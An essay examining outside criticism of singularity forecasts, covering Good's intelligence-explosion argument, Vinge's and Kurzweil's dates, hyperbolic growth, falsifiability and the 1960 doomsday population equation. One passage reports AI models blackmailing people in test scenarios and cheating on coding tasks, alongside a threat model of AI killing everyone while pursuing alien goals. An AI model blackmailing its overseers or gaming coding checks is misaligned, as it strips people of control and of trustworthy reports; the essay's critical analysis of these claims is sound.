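# Outside Criticism of Singularity Forecasts: Testability, Unpredictability and Expertise

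## What singularity forecasts claim

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technology change so fast that past experience is a poor guide to what follows. The best-known route to one is an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because machines design better machines, and those machines design still better ones. Mathematicians, engineers and science-fiction writers have forecast a singularity since the 1960s, usually within a few decades of the time of writing. By 2026 the heads of several AI companies were saying publicly that it had begun.

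Outside critics of singularity forecasts object that no observation could prove the forecasts wrong, that it is inconsistent to call the future unknowable and then describe it confidently, and that the forecasters have not built the machines they describe. The strength of these objections depends on the forecast, because writers have used "singularity" for several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

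### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument on which most later forecasts lean. It runs like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
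3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The third step contains a small inference, which the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, then human designers are capable of making it. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design something better than itself, and the same holds for its successor.

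Most of Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but the intelligence explosion does not. Each machine could be more intelligent than the one that designed it without intelligence ever rising very far. If it went from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, then to 1.875, with each gain half the previous one, it would never reach 2. Good needed gains that do not shrink like this from one round of design to the next. In the passage that later writers quote, he supports this only by saying that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

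Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had made the same forecast in engineering terms. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times more would then produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a small percentage more than that would produce one with the latent intelligence of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that point science would develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had. His guess for the date, offered "for what it is worth", was 1978.

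The 1962 essay is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An associate editor of the book added in brackets at the end that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. By 1965 Good no longer named a year, but he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He declined to guess how its successors would work, since other machines would design them.

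### Vinge's deadline and Kurzweil's curves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its name and its most famous deadline. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He described four ways this could happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades.

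Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so he gave a date range for his own: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to predict what would happen next. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would open a comparable gap between themselves and people. He thought the change might take months or even days, and would mark a point where "our old models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had noticed the difficulty first, because their extrapolations now ran into an "opaque wall across the future". He also distinguished a mind like ours running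 very fast, which he called weakly superhuman, from a mind that is better in kind. He suspected that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would still not arrive at any human insight.

Vinge's essay also describes what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

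The inventor Ray Kurzweil adopted Vinge's word in his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence exceeds the collective intelligence of humanity. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, notes that he added the idea that people would merge with the machines and leave the limits of their bodies behind. To date the singularity, Kurzweil plotted how much computation a fixed sum of money could buy each year, from electromechanical calculators to microchips. The points fell close to a smooth curve. He extended it to find when machines would match his estimate of the computation a human brain performs, and he also estimated when brain science would provide the software. He forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

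A dated forecast of this kind is only as accurate as its estimate of the brain's computing power. Vinge reported a 1992 workshop at which some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap takes twenty years and the larger one about sixty-six.

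### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Kurzweil's smooth curves and Good's explosion are easy to run together, since both involve growth that feeds on itself. The mathematics is different, though.

A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially. If it starts at 1, it reaches about a thousand after twenty years and about a million after forty. It is finite at every date, and no date on the curve is special.

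Now let the first doubling take two years and each later one half as long as the one before. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. There are infinitely many of them, and yet the times add up to four years:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

A simple formula that passes through all these points is $4/(4-t)$, where $t$ is the time in years. It gives 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. This is hyperbolic growth. The formula has no value at year four, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Both quantities equal exactly 2 after two years, which makes it hard to tell from early data which curve a quantity is following.

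The halving follows if computer speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the chips. Once the chips are twice as fast, the designers do two years of work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three months. Chalmers traces this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He treats it as logically separate from Good's argument, because machines could get faster without getting smarter, or smarter without getting faster.

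In practice, a hyperbolic forecast means that growth will speed up sharply before it hits a limit. Nobody sensible expects a physical quantity to become infinite. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere, and argues only that human brains are unlikely to be near the limit. Vinge also rejected the literal reading. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), his notes for a conference talk, he explained that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

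Suppose feedback makes a quantity $x$ grow at a rate proportional to $x^{1+\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is below zero, growth is slower than that. If $\varepsilon$ is even slightly above zero, the formula has $x$ reaching infinity in a finite time. (In the four-year example $\varepsilon$ is 1.) Sandberg (2009) reviewed the published models of a singularity and found that, across them, even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether returns to improvement rise or fall as the work goes on, which Good's four steps leave open.

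### Three schools and three claims

Yudkowsky, a founder of the movement to make advanced AI safe, was tired of seeing different singularity forecasts "mashed up into Singularity paste". In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
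| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could know what they will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
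| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the runaway produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. That person assumes that human-era trends will survive the arrival of minds whose choices, according to the strong event-horizon claim, no human can predict. The person also assumes that progress will keep its old pace once researchers think at the speed of transistors, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. The strong claims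 also conflict in a way Yudkowsky does not spell out. If the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably say that intelligence will shoot up to the physical limits.

Refuting Kurzweil's dates therefore does not refute Good's argument. A forecaster also cannot use Kurzweil's precise dates and then, when asked for details, fall back on Vinge's claim that we can't predict what happens after the singularity.

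In 1998, in comments on Vinge's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had distinguished three claims, much as Yudkowsky would later distinguish schools. "Verticality" is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that someone will create artificial intelligence far beyond the human level. "Unpredictability" is the claim that what follows cannot be known beforehand, which is stronger than saying that we do not know it now. Vinge seemed to hold all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two proved true but the future turned out to be foreseeable, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. He thought the question purely verbal but worth settling, and he doubted the unpredictability claim himself.

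Each of these claims could be true without the others. Technology might advance extremely fast without superintelligence if millions of machines, none cleverer than a good human scientist, did research around the clock, and people might still foresee roughly where the research was heading. A superintelligence might exist but change the world slowly because it had to wait for experiments, factories and permits. And human affairs might be so sensitive to small accidents that nobody could foresee the next century, even if technology advanced slowly and no machine ever surpassed human intelligence.

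These distinctions help in reading the 2026 announcements of the singularity. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they conceded, as Kahn reports, that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". As evidence, they cited a surge in new businesses and in how fast those businesses grew. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, announced the singularity in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) used the term to mean that AI speeds up science and technology until humans struggle to keep pace. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity". The reporter in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean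 that the technology can improve itself.

The Collisons and Clark were therefore claiming near-vertical progress, and the report on Altman describes the first turn of Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. None of these claims amounts to Vinge's wall, the point beyond which the future can't be predicted. Clark quoted Vinge on discarding our models, but then told the assembled economists to expect faster science, great wealth and potentially great peril.

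### Who counts as an outside critic

In this report, an outside critic is someone who assesses these forecasts but does not belong to the community working to prevent harm from advanced AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker is one example. Another is the chip pioneer Gordon Moore, who doubted that any singularity would come, although forecasters often cite his law. Outside critics can have relevant expertise, as Moore did.

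Some of the sharpest objections came from people who accept much of the forecast. Yudkowsky was criticizing confused thinking on his own side. Bostrom, who doubted unpredictability in 1998, later became perhaps the best-known academic arguing that superintelligence should be taken seriously. The economist Robin Hanson, who commented on Vinge alongside Bostrom, thought that people would probably begin to see new kinds of minds within a century, including human minds copied into computers, but he still asked Vinge to disavow the opaque wall. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, but he rejected the hardware extrapolation behind several of the famous dates because he thought the main bottleneck was software and no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

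## The objection that the forecast cannot be tested

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount. Astronomers photographing the stars during an eclipse could have found otherwise. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, whose followers could use a feeling of inferiority to explain both why one man pushes a child into a river and why another drowns trying to save one. Because the theory fitted whatever anyone did, Popper thought its fit with the facts did not support it.

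Critics think the singularity forecast is more like Adler's theory than Einstein's. Believers say the intelligence explosion is starting if machines improve quickly, and still on its way if they improve slowly. If 2045 passes without a singularity, believers can name a later year.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a related charge in *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012). A fideist believes on faith, without the support of reason or evidence. They examined how people justify belief in events that are momentous, unseen and far off, and concluded that belief in an intelligence explosion had no sound argument behind it, either from first principles or from experience. They criticized the grounds for the belief without concluding that no explosion will happen, so their criticism counts much more against someone who is certain of the singularity than against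 someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance.

Popper's criterion is also weaker than some critics suppose. He used it to separate science from other kinds of thought, and he did not hold that untestable ideas are false or meaningless. Atomism was speculation for some two thousand years before chemists and physicists found ways to test it. If nobody can test the singularity forecast, then by Popper's criterion it isn't yet science, but it could still be true.

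### Literal, metaphorical or meaningless

One trilemma in the philosophical literature is meant to show that the forecaster faces a problem whether the word "singularity" has a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning.

Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a mathematical formula has no value. Physicists find one at the centre of a black hole and another in the simple formula for water circling a drain, in which speed equals a constant divided by the distance from the centre. That formula gives an infinite speed at the centre, but no water moves infinitely fast, so physicists conclude that the formula is incomplete. On this reading, a technological singularity would also be a quirk of the mathematics that nobody should expect to see in the world.

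In its metaphorical sense, "singularity" means a transformation of human life by technology, and the usual evidence for it is a set of curves showing accelerating progress. The objection here is that the data underdetermine the forecast, because an incompatible hypothesis, the logistic curve or S-curve, fits them just as well. This curve rises like an exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

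And if the word has no sense, then "a singularity is likely soon" says nothing, and there is nothing to test.

The literal reading applies to few of the main forecasters, since Chalmers and Vinge both rejected infinite growth. The charge that the forecast is meaningless is also hard to sustain. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is clear enough for people to disagree about whether one will exist, and Popper explicitly rejected falsifiability as a test of meaning.

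The underdetermination argument is better. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years without limit, while another starts out the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After ten years the first is 32 and the second is 31, and no realistic measurement of technological progress could tell them apart. After twenty years they are about 1,000 and 500, and after thirty about 33,000 and 970. Anyone who says which curve it is with only the first ten years of data must be relying on something other than the data.

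That applies to the sceptic as well, because the early data don't show a ceiling either. The trilemma appeals to a general law to settle the question, on the grounds that animal populations level off when they run short of food and space, so technology should too. Most forecasters already accept that there is a ceiling somewhere, but they dispute its height, which the law doesn't predict. Progress that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would follow an S-curve and still transform human life. The argument is also aimed at forecasts that extend curves, as Kurzweil's did. Good gave a mechanism, so his critics have to say where it fails.

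A worse problem with the metaphorical reading is that it can make a forecast impossible even to confirm. When Clark, Altman and the Collisons announced in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, no agreed observation could settle whether they were right, because each had a different event in mind. A forecaster can fix this by saying beforehand what would count as the singularity, for instance that the world economy doubles within a year. Without such a statement, setting a deadline doesn't help, because people will disagree when it arrives about whether the forecast came true.

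### Theories with nothing to say about earlier systems

A more recent version of the objection came from inside the AI industry. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run the AI company Mechanize and report that their critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book's thesis is that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences alien to ours and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

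Barnett and his co-authors set a reasonable standard: a theory of how training shapes AI should also make predictions about existing AIs. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent machines. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence before they believe in one.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that the evidence goes against the theory that AIs have alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of AI models behaving badly, such as blackmailing people in test scenarios and cheating on coding tasks, and had said that the theory predicts exactly this. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is recognisably human, so it fits a theory of human drives better. They add that the alien-drives theory would most naturally lead one to expect AI to plot to kill everyone, yet the millions of people who use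 AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it doing so.

These two complaints are hard to reconcile. If daily experience with chatbots counts against the theory, the theory has consequences for existing systems and can be tested. I think critics can still complain about the theory's supporters, on the grounds that whenever new evidence seems to go against them, they say their view was compatible with it all along. Popper drew the same distinction between a theory and its supporters when he wrote about Marxism. He thought that Marx had made real predictions, that they had failed, and that Marx's followers had rescued the theory by reinterpreting it.

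Defenders of long-range forecasts also reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say in which minute. This is true of atoms, but physicists can be so confident only because they have observed enormous numbers of them decay, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Also, people who can predict an endpoint can often predict the path too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where to point a telescope next week to see it.

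The essay criticizes forecasts of extinction, and a reader could accept all of it and still expect an intelligence explosion. But its standard can also be applied to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and Good's argument meets it fairly well. If machines will one day design better machines than people can, then weaker machines should first take over parts of the design work, and progress should speed up as they take over more, unless something else holds it back. A forecaster could use that last condition to excuse a failed prediction. The claim is testable if the forecaster says in advance that a shortage of chips might hold progress back, and by how much, but not if they bring up the shortage only after progress disappoints. Vinge met this requirement in 1993, when he described the levelling-off in hardware that people would see if he was wrong.

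### What quiet years show

The claim "an intelligence explosion will happen" can be confirmed by an explosion but never refuted by waiting, because one might always come later. The claim "no intelligence explosion will happen by 2045" can be tested either way, since an explosion before 2045 would refute it and reaching 2045 without one would confirm it. Popper knew about the asymmetry in the first claim, which applies to any statement that something exists somewhere. One sighting can confirm that a white raven exists, but no number of failed searches can refute it.

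By Popper's standard, the sceptic who says "it will never happen" makes a better scientific claim than someone who forecasts an explosion without a date, because one explosion would refute the sceptic. This is no reason to think the sceptic is right. A forecast with a deadline, such as "an explosion will happen by 2045", can also be refuted.

Even without a refutation, evidence can shift belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the explosion will come within the next thirty years, with every year equally likely. Picture sixty equally likely tickets, thirty of them marked with one year each and thirty marked "not in this window". Each quiet year removes one ticket. After fifteen quiet years, forty-five tickets remain and fifteen of them carry a year, so the forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, should be 15/45, or 33%. After twenty-five quiet years it should be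 5/35, or 14%. In general, after $t$ quiet years it is

$$\frac{30-t}{60-t}$$

which reaches zero when the window closes.

The starting credence matters a good deal. A forecaster who begins at 90% should still be at 82% after fifteen quiet years and at 60% after twenty-five. Confident believers and doubters can therefore update correctly on the same quiet decades and still disagree sharply until near the end of the forecast period.

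A forecaster can cancel this loss of credence by moving the window. Suppose that after fifteen quiet years, when credence should have fallen to 33%, the forecaster announces a 50% chance of an explosion within the *next* thirty years. If the forecaster does this every fifteen years, the stated credence never falls below a third, however long nothing happens.

Keeping the old forecasts recovers the lost evidence. Each of them gave a 25% chance to its first fifteen years. Over sixty years the forecaster makes four such forecasts, and if they were sound, the chance that all four fifteen-year periods would pass without the predicted event was $0.75^4$, or about 32%. An observer who began with even odds between this series of forecasts and the view that nothing would happen in those sixty years should now give the forecasts about 24%, while the forecaster still says 50%.

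A forecaster can have honest reasons for moving a window. They may have thought from the start that the explosion could well come in years thirty-one to sixty, or may have learned something new about the speed of progress. But if one result of an experiment would raise their credence, the other must lower it, so treating both as encouraging is a mathematical error. For example, if success and failure are equally likely, and success would raise the credence from 50% to 60%, then failure must lower it to 40%.

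### A singularity with a date

One forecast of a literal singularity reached its date in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, predicted in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

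Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against nature, improve its living conditions and so grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, $N$:

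$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0\,N^{\,1+1/k}$$

This is the feedback equation behind hyperbolic growth, with $1/k$ in the place of $\varepsilon$. They fitted its solution to twenty-four published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that $k$ was very close to 1:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Population on this curve doubles each time the number of years remaining halves. The three noted that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

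Von Foerster and his colleagues gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so choosing a single day was showmanship. The best-fitting date fell in mid-November 2026. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), the New York Times reported at the time that von Foerster had looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. November 13 was also his birthday. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was a joke and that the science did not support it.

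The formula itself did well for a generation. The table sets its mid-year values beside rounded United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the same in 1994, roughly halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

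The forecast's failure showed up much earlier in the growth rate. The formula implied that population would grow by about 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*) and was below 2% by 1990. The feedback had therefore stopped working in the 1970s, but population was already ahead of the forecast, which hid the failure for about another fifteen years. Whether growth is still speeding up is a better test of a runaway-growth forecast than the total, which can stay on schedule long after the speeding up has stopped.

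People could also test the forecast before the predicted day. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the latest year the margin of error allowed, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives a population of about 31 billion in mid-2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives the actual number as around 8.3 billion. The forecast was easy to refute because it gave a number for every year along the way, which is what Barnett and his co-authors ask of theories about AI.

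Some demographers had objected from the start that the formula must fail, because no population can double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That limit means growth had to fall short of the formula eventually, but it doesn't explain why this happened so soon. Cohen told Gibbs that the formula failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, called the failure a warning against extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

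The feedback loop had two links: more people produced better technology, and better technology allowed more people. The second link broke when richer societies began having smaller families. Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled, and suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers without more births. The population data can't settle whether it will, but they do show that a feedback loop can run for centuries and then stop within a decade or two because a link fails that the people fitting the curve had taken for granted.

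A believer could also have defended the formula by moving the doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version of the model, which still fits reasonably well with doomsday at about 2100 and $k$ at 1.17. With three constants to adjust, a determined believer could keep defending the forecast for a long time.

### Did the authors mean it?

Since the month von Foerster's forecast appeared, people have disagreed about whether he believed it. Science News took the date at face value in its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). Time magazine said he did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem.

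MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and still could not decide whether his doomsday article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. He defended the article vigorously against its critics, and once wrote a withering reply to a letter before learning that the letter was a joke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, had discussed the article with von Foerster and remembers it as tongue-in-cheek. On this account, the article was meant to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and to persuade people to limit population growth before nature limited it for them. Birchenall would then be refuting something that was never meant as a prediction.

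The text gives some support to both sides. Its subtitle makes doomsday conditional on growth continuing as before, and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. But the authors wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

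The two readings differ in what could refute them. "Population will approach infinity around 2026" is a forecast, and it was wrong. "Population will approach infinity around 2026 if it keeps growing in the same way" follows from the fitted equation, and no census could contradict it, because a count that didn't fit the equation would only show that growth had changed. Von Foerster and his co-authors returned to the subject in 1962 with an article on "projections" versus "forecasts". Anyone who says that a singularity will arrive if present trends continue can likewise explain a failure by saying that the trends changed. To turn the claim into a forecast, they have to say how likely the trends are to continue.

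## The objection that an unpredictable event cannot support confident forecasts

Many people who say that nobody can see past the singularity also describe what comes after it. Some expect paradise and others extinction. Critics call this inconsistent, because if the future after superintelligence is unknowable, nobody can justify a confident forecast of it.

In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, the journalist Cook (2026) wrote that by definition no one will have any idea what a superintelligence is up to, and that its goals will be ones "we cannot begin to fathom". In the next sentence he said it was wise to assume that it would probably care about people no more than people care about ants or spiders. Indifference to people is a fact about a mind's goals, so this assumption conflicts with his claim that we cannot begin to fathom them.

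*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes a related complaint about technology's "prophets", who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Anyone who offers that protection must be able to predict something about what a superintelligence would do.

The objection doesn't apply to forecasts of the date. A family can know that a solicitor will read out a will on Friday without knowing who inherits. Similarly, Vinge could set a deadline for superhuman intelligence and still say that nobody could predict what would come after it. His statement that the human era would then end is harder to reconcile with that claim, because it is a prediction about what comes after.

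### What full unpredictability would rule out

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for early work on digital money, doubted that being unpredictable makes an event special, and asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future. If unpredictability defines a singularity, he wrote, then the stock market is an "ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. People in the 1440s did not foresee a society in which most adults could read.

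His examples also show that unpredictability comes in degrees. People who can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July still know that July will be warmer than January. Investors don't know which way the market will move tomorrow, but they know that a 1% move is far more likely than a 20% move. Szabo's comparison therefore counts against Vinge's wall, but it also allows for some forecasts, since a person who can't foresee the details of an event may still know a good deal about it.

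Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions end with "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world", which stops inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does for religious believers. He thought the idea also made people feel helpless. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what would come after the singularity.

Bostrom raised a more practical objection in 1998. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can know that one way of bringing it about will turn out better than another, so there would be no reason to choose careful preparation over recklessness. Yet in the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge asks whether people can guide events that they cannot avoid. That question only makes sense if some things people do before the singularity have foreseeable effects after it.

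Bostrom thought that some predictions about a superintelligence were possible. He predicted that it would spread into space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several independent agents were competing, economics would explain some of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who commented on Vinge alongside Bostrom, added that theorists can discover limits on what any machine will ever do. Relativity gives strong grounds for thinking that nothing can signal faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution. Nielsen considered the future predictable if some possibilities deserve more credence than others, even if none is certain.

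### How Vinge gave up "unknowable"

Hanson had collected these comments, and Vinge replied to each. The discussion then moved to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would transform human life. Vinge was surprised that his critics mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Most people he had met doubted instead that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

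Vinge had compared people trying to understand such minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. He argued that any mind that can reason abstractly can learn the general nature of a much more capable one. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, thought that even insects do better than the analogy implies. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it generally does well by treating people as large animals to avoid. Finney concluded that people might make simple, correct predictions about a superintelligence without following its thoughts. However, the butterfly's rule fails when a farmer sprays the field, because nothing in its experience of large animals resembles insecticide.

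Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He said that progress in a superhuman world would at least be different in kind from past progress, and less knowable.

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted on 7 September that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and had little objection to Vinge's new phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson thought the remaining radical claim was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might become unimaginable to us over a billion years, but Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson wanted an argument for that claim.

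Nine days later, in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the advances that followed would be qualitatively less understandable than earlier ones. He liked to speculate about the rest, usually after acknowledging that he "shouldn't have any business doing so". He ranked a very sudden takeoff first among the possibilities, followed by a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software.

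This position is consistent, since a person can think one outcome more likely than another and admit that the ranking is a rough guess. It is also much less striking than the original. Hanson replied the same day that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and he gave up trying to hold a focused discussion of the idea.

### The growth of knowledge

Vinge's retreat doesn't answer a more general argument, which Popper made in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Historicism was Popper's name for the belief that laws of history let people predict where society is heading, and his main target was Marxism. The core of the argument, as *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets it out, is this:

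1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second step almost obvious, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it.

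Unlike the simple charge of inconsistency, this argument also challenges the predicted dates, since the arrival of superintelligence depends on discoveries too. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, applied it to Kurzweil, comparing his exponential laws to the laws of development that Marxists thought they had found. Perone thought speculation about AI was valuable, but objected to people who gave it the status of science.

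The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, takes Popper's argument further. In *Against Bayesianism*, Walker and Deutsch discuss someone in 1900 forecasting the future of energy. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew it could supply power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy. Deutsch adds that even a forecaster who learned by magic that nuclear power was coming would have been wrong, because they would have expected it to replace most fossil fuels by about 1950 and so prevent global warming. They would not have foreseen an environmental movement that turned people against it.

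Deutsch therefore separates prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Times Higher Education's review of his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, traces prophecy to an inability to imagine future knowledge. In a passage from the book that Zender quotes, Deutsch denies that any good explanation can give even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. When Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, Deutsch said that people should "absolutely not" use such figures to set priorities. He made an exception for numbers that come from a good explanation, such as the probability of a collision with an asteroid from the asteroid belt.

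If Deutsch is right, his objection also applies to sceptics' probabilities. Saying there is a 1% chance of superintelligence this century would be as much a prophecy as saying there is a 90% chance. One of Zender's examples of a failed prophecy is a sceptical one. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that physicists had already found all the more important fundamental laws, shortly before quantum mechanics and relativity were developed.

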